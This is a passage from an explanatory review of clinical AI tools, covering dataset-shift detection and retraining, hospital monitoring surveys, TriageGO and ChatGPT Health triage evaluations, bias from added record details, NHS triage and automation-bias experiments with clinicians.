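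Subasri and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may be related to differences between the city centre and the suburbs, and to nursing homes, which sent relatively more patients to the community hospitals. The academic hospitals also had 2.35 times as many encounters overall, and nearly four times as many for tumours. Their data would have included most kinds of patient treated in the suburbs, whereas the community hospitals' data would have included far fewer people with cancer. The larger amount of data may also have helped, but the study does not separate its effect from that of the wider mix of patients.

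The researchers detected no shift from COVID-19 when they treated the pandemic as a single period. With the 14-day window, they detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Comparing months of patients at once can hide a brief change, even a severe one. The data end in August 2020, before vaccination, so the study could not test the method on the change vaccination caused, which is the change it is least able to detect.

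### Transfer learning and retraining after an alarm

Transfer learning is one remedy when a model moves between hospitals. The team trained a model on data from several hospitals, then fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on data from the hospital that would use it. They changed only the final layer of the network, so a hospital would need much less data than it would to build its own model.

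Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 on average at both academic and community hospitals. For community hospitals, training only on other community data raised it by 0.05, though the difference is too small to mean much. But as the team fine-tuned a model on more community data, its performance at academic hospitals steadily declined.

Fine-tuning a model built for the right type of hospital improved the results everywhere except at hospital 2, where the best model came from leaving out the data from hospital 3. These two hospitals differed most in their share of patients in one diagnostic group, mainly people receiving palliative care, for whom the model worked worst. A hospital choosing a model from elsewhere therefore needs to know which patients the model was trained on, as well as how many.

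The second remedy was to retrain the model when the detector raised an alarm. In a simulation covering March 2019 to August 2020, this worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best results came from updating every 120 days with data from the previous 60 days. Training for too long on recent patients caused "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses what it learned from earlier patients. The team appears to have chosen these settings on the same 18 months of data it used to measure the benefit, which would overstate the benefit a hospital could expect.

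Subasri and colleagues report that, during the pandemic, retraining the model after alarms raised its AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged (P = 0.007). This increase is implausibly large. The AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance. But the model's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 for the diagnostic groups the study describes, and the detector found no overall shift during the pandemic. The paper does not explain such a large drop. Retraining may well have helped, but the reported increase is not a reliable measure of how much.

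Retraining also brings back the delay that the detector was meant to avoid, because it requires patient outcomes and the alarm does not. Early in an epidemic, a hospital alerted to a shift would have reason to distrust its model but few completed records with which to retrain it. The new records may also reflect treatment that the old model prompted, a feedback loop that Subasri and colleagues list among the risks. They add that regulators have not clearly defined which parts of an authorised tool may change.

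### What a hospital must decide beforehand

A hospital needs to choose what to measure before it switches a tool on. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI models, recommends tracking predicted risks, the model's confidence and its inputs while outcomes are unavailable, then testing accuracy on new patients at intervals. It also recommends doing this separately for different groups, because stable overall results can hide a decline in one group. If an alert calls a nurse to the bedside, the number of alerts per day is also worth tracking, because it requires no outcome data and shows whether staff can still answer them all.

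The alarm level depends on how many false alarms the hospital can investigate and how large a shift it is willing to miss. The Toronto settings may not suit a smaller hospital. A ward with 50 admissions a week would need 20 weeks to collect 1,000 encounters if it counted each admission once. It could use a smaller sample, but would then detect only larger shifts. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation with retinal images from 44,135 patients, recommends trying a detector on past shifts before relying on it. A hospital could run its detector on records from early 2020 and see how soon it raised an alarm.

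Someone then has to investigate each alarm, because the P value does not identify the cause. The person or team responsible needs time, access to the laboratory and the record system, and the authority to change or suspend the tool. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* recommends a coordinated programme for this work, with measures to prevent declines in accuracy as well as respond to them.

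The hardest decision is when to switch the tool off. According to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a hospital had to switch off a widely used sepsis alert during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to the change in patients. A hospital might agree in advance to suspend a tool when its PPV falls below a set level, or when an alarm remains unexplained after a certain number of days. It should also agree on what staff will do instead, because ordinary triage misses patients too. Running the tool silently, so that staff no longer act on its predictions, is often better than removing it, because the hospital can keep comparing the predictions with outcomes and decide whether to bring the tool back.

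### How many hospitals check their tools

The best figures on local checks in the United States come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey. According to MedTech Dive, a *Health Affairs* study of the 2023 answers found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias.

Local checks seem to have become more thorough between 2023 and 2024. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the share that said they evaluated all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. In 2024, 58% said they evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after introducing them. The 2024 totals are higher, at 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for evaluation or monitoring after introduction, because they include hospitals that checked only a few of their models.

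Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and only about half of those surveyed in 2024 replied. Nearly a fifth of the respondents with predictive AI did not know whether their hospital monitored it after introducing it. The survey does not distinguish between kinds of monitoring, so a hospital that calculates an AUROC once a year can give the same answer as one that tests for a shift every day.

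## Emergency triage by trained scores and by language models

The neural network in the Toronto study estimated the risk of death for patients who already had a hospital bed. A triage nurse has only a few minutes to place a new arrival on one of the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index, usually before any test results are available. The index separates patients by risk. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an evaluation, published in 2003, of the index's second version at seven emergency departments. Hospitals admitted 83% of patients at the most urgent level and 4% at the least urgent. Within 60 days, 25% of patients at the most urgent level had died, compared with none at the least urgent.

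Basu also cites the Californian study by Sax and colleagues, in which nurses under-triaged patients who had recently been in intensive care 37% more often than others, and patients on high-risk medications 30% more often. Recent intensive care stays and medications are usually in the record, but a nurse with a full waiting room may not have time to look for them. Software can read the record in seconds, whether it is a score that developers have fitted to past emergency visits or a general language model, which learned mostly from text and which patients can also consult at home.

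### How TriageGO suggests a level

TriageGO is a trained score that suggests a triage level to the nurse. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe its use at three emergency departments in one American health system. The software takes the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, active medical problems and means of arrival. From these it estimates the probability of three outcomes:

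- critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care;
- emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of the decision about where the patient goes next;
- admission to hospital.

If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the software suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise it suggests level 3, 4 or 5, depending on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the suggestion within seconds and can accept it or assign a different level.

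The software also explains each suggestion in a sentence, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among contributors. In its simplest form,

prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₖ,

where each φ is the contribution of one input. To calculate it, a computer averages how much the prediction changes when that input becomes known, over every order in which the inputs could become known. Suppose the average patient has a 2% risk of needing critical care and a 70-year-old woman with dizziness has a 9% risk. The seven extra points might consist of four for low oxygen, two for age and one for a fast heart rate. If the nurse can see that the oxygen sensor has slipped off the woman's finger, she has a good reason to reject the suggestion.

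These explanations describe how the model calculated the risk, but that calculation may reflect a misleading pattern in the records. The same method applied to the old pneumonia model would have listed asthma as a reason for low risk. A nurse might well have noticed the mistake, but she would have had to do so during a busy shift, without the time the pneumonia researchers had to study their model.

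TriageGO's main target is better than the invented hospital's, which counted only admissions to intensive care. TriageGO's target would also include a patient who died on an ordinary ward because intensive care was full. Admission to hospital is a weaker target because it depends on how cautious the local doctors are and how many beds they have. Each site has its own model, so the suggested levels from 3 to 5 partly reflect that site's past habits.

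### Before and after at three departments

The health system introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before and after each department started using it, covering 174,648 visits in all. The figures below for levels 1 and 2 are derived from the others by subtraction.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
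| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses assigned far more patients to the two least urgent levels. Departments often send these patients to a fast-track area, where staff can treat them without a bed. Patients at level 3 typically wait longest. After adjusting for other differences between the two periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without extra staff or space.

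Moving patients to lower levels is desirable if nurses had been overrating urgency, as they did in 28.9% of visits in California, but dangerous if some of those patients are seriously ill. The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after), although there were nearly 8,000 more visits. That could mean that the additional patients had minor complaints, that nurses stopped overrating urgency, or that they missed more sick people. To find out, researchers have to check which levels nurses had assigned to patients who later needed intensive care or emergency surgery. Levin and colleagues' analysis covers efficiency and money, so it cannot show which explanation is right. How often nurses accept the tool's suggestions would not show this either, because they may agree with the tool when it is right, when it repeats their own habits, or when they have stopped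 questioning it.

Nobody randomised the departments or the patients, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. The season is a particular concern. The first department started in May 2021 and the last in April 2023, so comparing the 180 days before and after the change at these departments largely meant comparing winter with summer. The first department's winter was also that of 2020–21, when COVID-19 kept many people away from hospitals. The statistical adjustment may have dealt with some of this. The staggered start also helps, since a single event is unlikely to have coincided with the change at all three sites. A health system that staggers the introduction anyway could randomise the order of its departments, which would give much stronger evidence if it had enough of them.

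The financial results depend heavily on the assumption about how costs change with the number of patients. Revenue rose by $15.4 million, but the researchers estimated costs instead of measuring them. When they assumed that 70% of a department's costs were fixed, the operating margin rose by $12.6 million. When they assumed that every visit costs the same, as policy researchers usually do, it rose by only $0.9 million. For a crowded department, a tool that raised efficiency by 5% would pay for itself if it cost up to $66.02 a visit under the first assumption, or up to $4.69 under the second.

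Levin and colleagues are also not independent of the vendor. Three of the eight authors, including Levin, have posts at Danaher Diagnostics, and a fourth works for Radiometer. Both companies belong to the group that sells TriageGO. This does not make the results wrong, but an independent team should repeat the study, as happened with Epic's sepsis model.

### What the pooled AUROC leaves out

Researchers have mostly tested other trained triage scores on stored records. The pooled AUROC of 0.874 mentioned earlier comes from *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026), which combined four studies. The 95% confidence interval for that average was 0.845 to 0.898. For a hospital considering such a tool, the prediction interval of 0.803 to 0.922 is more relevant, because it gives the range in which the AUROC in a new but similar setting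 would probably fall. The studies' results varied far more than chance would explain (I² = 94.4%), and four studies are too few to show why.

The review also found four studies that compared a model directly with conventional triage on the same patients. The models' AUROCs were 0.065 to 0.120 higher. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how well a nurse does with a model's advice, which is how TriageGO is meant to be used. The nurse and the model together may do better than either alone if she follows its good suggestions and rejects the bad ones, but may do worse than the model alone if she does the opposite.

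Ashour and colleagues estimated how many patients these results would affect. Under their assumptions, for every 10,000 visits, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and wrongly rate 45 to 120 more patients as urgent. If the low and high ends of the two ranges belong together, that is three or four extra false alarms for each additional critically ill patient found, a trade-off many departments would accept. But these are projections that depend on the threshold and the base rate. The gaps the review found in calibration and external validation also matter here, because a threshold set at a 5% risk means little if the true risk at that score is 2%.

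### A structured test of ChatGPT Health

A language model is trained to predict the next word in a large collection of text. That text probably includes many descriptions of heart attacks and strokes, but nobody has fitted the model to a table of emergency patients with a recorded outcome for each. It therefore has no stated prediction target and, unless asked, doesn't give a probability that a hospital could use to set a threshold. Patients can also use it without visiting a hospital. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people how urgently to seek care.

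Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it within days of the launch. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version contained only symptoms and medical history, and the other added objective findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. This made 60 vignettes, or short written cases. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels:

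- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms;
- B: make an appointment for some time in the next few weeks;
- C: get medical attention in the next 24 to 48 hours;
- D: leave for an emergency department immediately.

The team then varied four details of each vignette. The patient was a man or a woman, and Black or white. The patient might or might not quote a misleading remark from someone else, such as a friend who thought it was nothing serious, and might or might not mention a barrier to care, such as poor insurance or a lack of transport. These combinations gave 16 variants of each vignette and 960 answers in total. Because everything else stayed the same, the researchers could attribute a consistent difference between variants to the detail they had changed. The race comparison is slightly uneven because the text mentioned race only for Black patients.

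Three physicians on the team decided which answers were acceptable by independently assigning triage levels using published guidelines. Their agreement was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. They accepted one level for half the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the other half.

*Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, which accompanies the study, gives the physicians' reasons. In one case, a 45-year-old has had two brief episodes of numbness in one arm in a week, which may be a warning of a stroke. British guidelines require a specialist to see such patients within 24 hours. The physicians accepted C or D because a rapid outpatient clinic, if one is available, can be as good as an emergency department. A chatbot cannot determine whether one is available. C also allows up to 48 hours, so a patient could follow the advice and still see a specialist a day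 later than the guidelines permit.

### Two scenarios behind the figure of 52%

In vignettes with one correct triage level, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. Its answers were correct 93.0% of the time at level B and 76.9% at level C, but only 35.2% at level A and 48.4% at level D, the emergency level. It under-triaged the other 33 of 64 emergency answers (51.6%), recommending that the patient see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

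The 64 answers concern only two patients. One is a 36-year-old man or woman with an asthma attack that four uses of an inhaler have not relieved. The other is 23 and has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The team also tested four textbook emergencies separately: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The table shows how many answers under-triaged the patient.

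| Emergency | With objective findings | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The asthma scenario accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Without it, the error rate would be 5 in 32, or 16%. Adding the textbook emergencies to the original two scenarios would make the rate 33 in 192, or 17%. None of these percentages estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users, because the researchers chose the cases and their proportions.

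The failures are still serious, because the model's explanations often mentioned the danger. In the asthma case, the explanation noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, a sign of failing breathing, but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how the illness is likely to develop. This is plausible, although two scenarios are a small basis for a general rule. The symptoms-only version of the asthma case is also more debatable than the other, because it omits the carbon dioxide reading, which is much of the evidence for an emergency. An attack that persists after four doses may be reason enough to go to hospital, but doctors who saw only that version might have disagreed more.

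Adding objective findings raised the model's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly because it recommended fewer unnecessary visits. For a patient with a mild sore throat, the model recommended a doctor in 13 of 16 answers when it had no test results, and in none when a streptococcus test was negative. In diabetic ketoacidosis, however, it under-triaged no patients on symptoms alone, but five when it was also given their normal potassium and kidney function results. People at home rarely have such results, so they would usually get the more cautious advice.

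The measured rate of under-triage depends on which levels the physicians accept as well as on the model's answers. In the vignettes where they accepted either C or D, the model stayed within that range in 99.5% of answers, but it picked C, the less urgent level, in 72.7%. If the physicians had accepted only D, those C answers would have counted as under-triage.

### A friend's reassurance, race and crisis messages

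In vignettes with two acceptable levels, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers with a misleading remark from a friend or relative and 3.3% of answers without one. The reported odds ratio of 11.7 makes the effect sound larger than it was, since the odds ratio calculated directly from those percentages is about 4.5. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that compares variants of the same vignette, and most vignettes hardly shifted at all. Of the 32 answers that shifted after such a remark, 30 stayed within the acceptable range. In the clearer cases, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark than without it, but the difference could be due to chance.

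The study found no significant effect of race, sex or barriers to care. Among urgent and emergency cases, the model under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of answers and white patients in 14.3%. The data are compatible with anything from an eight-point advantage for Black patients to a 14-point disadvantage, so an important bias remains possible. In the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, the model under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. A gap this large would often arise by chance with so few answers, but it is worth testing again with many more answers.

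The study also examined a banner that directs users to an American suicide and crisis line. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the patient gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 when normal laboratory results were included, although such results do not indicate how much danger the patient is in. Across seven scenarios, it appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted, with fewer banners for patients at greater risk. The detailed results in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* clearly show that the banner is unreliable, but they are only weak evidence that it favours lower-risk patients. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers for patients who had thought of a method and in 25 of 128 for the others, and nearly all of those 25 came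 from one scenario.

### Disputes about the answer format

The test told the model to reply with a letter from A to D, which few people ask of a chatbot, and to choose a level even if it would normally ask questions first. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to the study, argues that these conditions affected the results. The researchers repeated the test with the original prompts and with versions rewritten in the words a patient might use. To isolate the effect of the forced choice, they ran the rewritten versions with and without an instruction to reply with a single letter. A physician with emergency experience, who had not seen any of the models' answers, checked that each rewrite was faithful to the original and conveyed the same urgency.

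The objection has some force. One of the answers that counted as under-triage for ketoacidosis also told the patient to seek emergency care sooner if vomiting persisted. A free conversation could have made that warning more prominent, or established that the patient was already vomiting. But someone still has to turn several pieces of conditional advice into a decision. Judges did this in the reply's analysis by assigning a triage level to each answer, whereas at home a frightened or confused patient has to do it. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled studies in which real users left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice, so a natural conversation could also go worse than their test.

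Newer models may do better than ChatGPT Health, which ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, in January. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three general models on questions about breathing problems, the same area as the asthma failure. Among 50 answers to high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The cases were different, so the drop from 88% in the asthma scenario does not measure progress. The gap between the best and worst models shows that a result for one chatbot is weak evidence of how another will perform.

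### One added detail in the record

Hospitals might also use language models to decide which waiting patients to see first. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an experiment in which Philip Jarrett and colleagues tested this use with records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts. They paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open-source models which patient should be seen first. The correct answer was the patient who had deteriorated, whereas in the ChatGPT Health test it was based on the judgement of three physicians.

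Given neutral clinical information, all three models did much better than chance at picking the patient who later deteriorated. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. In the worst results across the models and hospitals, describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department made a model switch to the wrong patient in 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in 9.5%. The effects varied widely. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm. The finding on race agrees with the ChatGPT Health study.

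Almost any change to a prompt can change a close decision, so part of the 9% may be due to instability. The comparison of neutral with stigmatising wording is more informative, because both versions add something to the summary. The stigmatising version did more harm in every case, by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. But this comparison does not isolate tone, because the paired phrases also describe different medical facts. One neutral phrase was "established patient with multiple chronic conditions", and its stigmatising counterpart mentioned 17 visits in the past year. Another pair contrasted opioid use disorder under treatment with heroin injected the same day. Injecting heroin that day could reasonably raise a doctor's estimate of the risk, but would hardly lower it.

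The models probably learned this bias from their training text. Staff have long called some patients "frequent flyers" and taken their complaints less seriously, and notes written with that attitude resemble the text that models learn from. A score fitted to hospital records could acquire the same bias if staff had overlooked illness in frequent visitors.

The experiment compared two patients at a time, while a real queue may contain 30, and neither hospital used the models on patients. But any hospital could run the same test on its own records before adopting a tool, by pairing past patients, adding the details it is worried about and counting how often the ranking gets worse.

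### Local fitting, repeatability and who sees the patient

TriageGO has a separate model for each emergency department, while ChatGPT Health uses the same model for everyone, however far they live from a hospital. Fitting a score to local data should make its probabilities more accurate, but the score may need refitting when patients or practices change.

A language model may lose less performance than conventional machine learning when it moves to a new setting. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using language models for emergency triage with conventional machine learning. The language models coped better with missing data and with differences between development and test data. The study also examined bias by sex and race together, which its title describes as pervasive. The other two studies found no effect of race,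 which suggests that whether a study finds bias depends on the model and the test. OpenAI can also change its model without a hospital's knowledge, so a favourable test result may soon no longer apply to the model in use.

A fitted formula gives the same result whenever a nurse enters the same values. A language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers. Developers can reduce the randomness by making the model nearly always choose the most likely word. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tried this with Japanese vignettes. The answers became more reproducible, but the model still under-triaged urgent cases with clear warning signs. ChatGPT Health also gave fairly consistent but wrong answers about the asthma patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked each variant only once, so within a single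 vignette they could not separate random variation from the effects of race or a friend's remark.

For a patient, the most important difference is who acts on the advice. A nurse using TriageGO is looking at the patient when the suggestion appears, and can see signs that are not among the tool's inputs, such as grey skin and sweating. She has the authority to overrule the tool based on what she sees, although experiments have shown that wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate. A person who consults ChatGPT Health at home usually has no professional present and no vital sign measurements. If the advice to wait is wrong, nobody else will find out until the person gets worse.

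The same gap complicates research on such tools. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compared two patient-facing triage tools with the levels nurses had assigned in 10,030 emergency visits. Unlike the tools, the nurses had seen the patients and taken their vital signs, so some of the disagreement reflects missing information rather than poor reasoning. Both tools under-triaged sudden neurological complaints more often than others, and for some of these, seeing a drooping face may be enough to show the urgency. The study's simulated patients could never answer "not sure" to one tool's questions, though real patients often would.

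A language model that ranks the patients in a hospital's waiting room falls between the two arrangements. Staff will eventually see every patient, but a patient the model wrongly places near the end of the queue may wait hours for the examination that would reveal the mistake. The European Union's AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

### AI triage in the NHS

Patients in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) often first contact a general practice or NHS 111, the service for urgent medical problems that are not emergencies. Many now describe their problem on an online form, which clinicians use to decide how soon the patient needs care and where. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* reports that some parts of the NHS already use AI in this process, but that little is known about how they use it, how well it works or for whom.

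Evidence from other primary care studies is mixed. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The lowest under-triage rate may be due to a stricter definition, which counted only errors that could cause harm. No study reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage, but the studies could easily have missed rare harm. In one, reviewers individually examined 21 critical assessments and found that none had endangered the patient. Even if 13% of such assessments were dangerous, a sample of 21 would have a one-in-twenty chance of including no dangerous ones.

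Patients do not always act on a tool's advice either. In another study in the review, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or recovered, and others may have ignored a correct warning. Testing the tool's accuracy cannot distinguish these possibilities, so an evaluation has to follow patients after they receive the advice.

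DECIDE, a publicly funded research centre run by the University of Oxford and RAND Europe, is evaluating AI triage at first contact with the NHS, mainly in general practice. It starts by asking what counts as AI triage and which suppliers offer it. It then asks how practices use the tools, how well they work, how they are monitored and whether they affect some groups differently. The researchers also want to know what patients and staff would consider good triage, and how to connect a practice's system safely with triage through the NHS App, which could reach patients before they contact a practice. They also ask what monitoring would help the NHS decide whether to adopt, continue or stop using such a service.

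## What clinicians do when the advice is wrong

A nurse's power to overrule TriageGO helps patients only if she rejects the wrong suggestions and accepts the right ones. Ordinary records, like those of the care-management programme, seldom show how well reviewers do this, because nobody records what the reviewer would have decided without the tool. Researchers therefore run experiments using cases with known answers, and deliberately include bad advice.

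### Wrong suggestions about X-rays and mammograms

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. In 2022 and early 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On two cases without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw six cases with a model's ratings, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

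The accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased ones lowered it by 11.3. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas that had most influenced the model. When a biased model was really detecting old age, the heatmap highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs, so the fault was visible. The biased models still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw heatmaps. The difference of about two points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), and even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the loss.

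Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

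| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to accept a category that was too high, which in a clinic could lead to unnecessary tests. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging mentions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. Those 12 may have been harder than the rest, which could explain part of the 60-point drop but probably not all of it.

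A tool can also mislead by raising no alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen many cases on which the AI was wrong, but its results suggest that clinicians may be reassured by the absence of an alert. That would make it even harder to find the patients whom a triage score or sepsis alert has missed.

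People also defer to wrong advice from other people. In another experiment in the same review, physicians received identical wrong advice that supposedly came from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount whichever the source.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive-care room

Doctors did much better in a more realistic experiment with more obvious errors. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) set up a room in London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher acting as the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care physicians treated six simulated patients with sepsis, choosing hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI system and could revise their own. They also said whether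 they would stop the system if it were about to give its doses automatically.

The researchers had made up all six recommendations, and two were unsafe. One would have sharply increased the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure in a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice because it also counts physicians who asked for a second opinion. A senior colleague would probably have rejected the unsafe dose, but the 29% does not include such requests, so it is not directly comparable with the 92%.

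Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using only extreme doses may have made the physicians look better at catching errors than they would be in practice. The physicians were also under no time pressure. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of them, showed that these physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe. But they looked no more often at its explanations, and they did not return to the chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. It seems they recognised the bad doses from their own knowledge.

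Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior ones in 28%. In one unsafe case per physician, the "nurse" followed a script and tried up to three times to persuade the physician to accept the advice. Only two physicians gave in, both junior.

### How review can lower accuracy

Suppose a tool is right on 90 of 100 cases, and a clinician working alone is right on 80. If the clinician follows all the advice, the team is right on 90. Now suppose she rejects half of the tool's ten wrong answers and a tenth of its 90 right ones. At best, she corrects all five of the wrong answers she rejects, but she also replaces nine right answers with wrong ones. The team is then right on at most 81 + 5 = 86 cases, which is better than the clinician alone but worse than the tool.

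This clinician is five times as likely to reject bad advice as good advice, yet her review lowers accuracy because the tool gives so much more good advice than bad. In general,

team accuracy = a × (1 − g) + (1 − a) × b × c,

where a is the tool's accuracy, g is the share of good advice the clinician rejects, b is the share of bad advice she rejects, and c is the chance that her own answer is right when she rejects bad advice (1 in the example). Review improves on the tool when

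(b × c) / g > a / (1 − a).

If a tool is right 90% of the time, a clinician reviewing its advice improves accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. In 100 cases, for example, if she corrected half of the 10 wrong answers and rejected only two of the 90 right ones, the final decision would be right in 93 cases.

The table keeps her original rejection rates and changes the accuracy of the tool.

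| Tool's accuracy | Clinician follows all advice | Clinician reviews advice | Clinician alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 82% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 80% |

A clinician who reviews the weakest tool's advice prevents many errors, but she would be more accurate without seeing it. She and a tool together are more accurate than either alone only when they are about equally accurate on their own.

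The intensive-care physicians were about three times as likely to stop unsafe advice as safe advice. If only ten of every 100 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who stopped advice at the same rates would stop about eight of those and 26 of the 90 safe ones. As with alerts, the share of vetoes that are mistaken depends on the base rate of unsafe advice, so it rises as the tool improves.

Counting cases gives all errors the same weight, though they rarely do the same harm. Preventing a fatal dose may well justify several needless vetoes, especially if the doctor's own dose is also acceptable in those cases. A hospital should weigh errors by their harm, as it does when setting an alert threshold, before deciding that review is not worthwhile.

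### Errors planted in a language model's advice

Language models give advice in fluent text, often with reasons, and this may make their mistakes harder to notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did.

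The researchers gave half of the physicians recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

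Those averages cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, they differed by about 28 points on the other three, for which one group received flawed advice. Some of that difference reflects the benefit of good advice to the other group. Because the trial had no group without advice, it cannot show how much worse physicians did with flawed advice than they would have done alone.

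The same willingness to revise an answer helps when the advice is right. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. They answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, consulted GPT-4 about each, and could then revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male actor and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female actor.

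The triage question had by far the most room for improvement. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose the correct answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have sent the patient home for a week.

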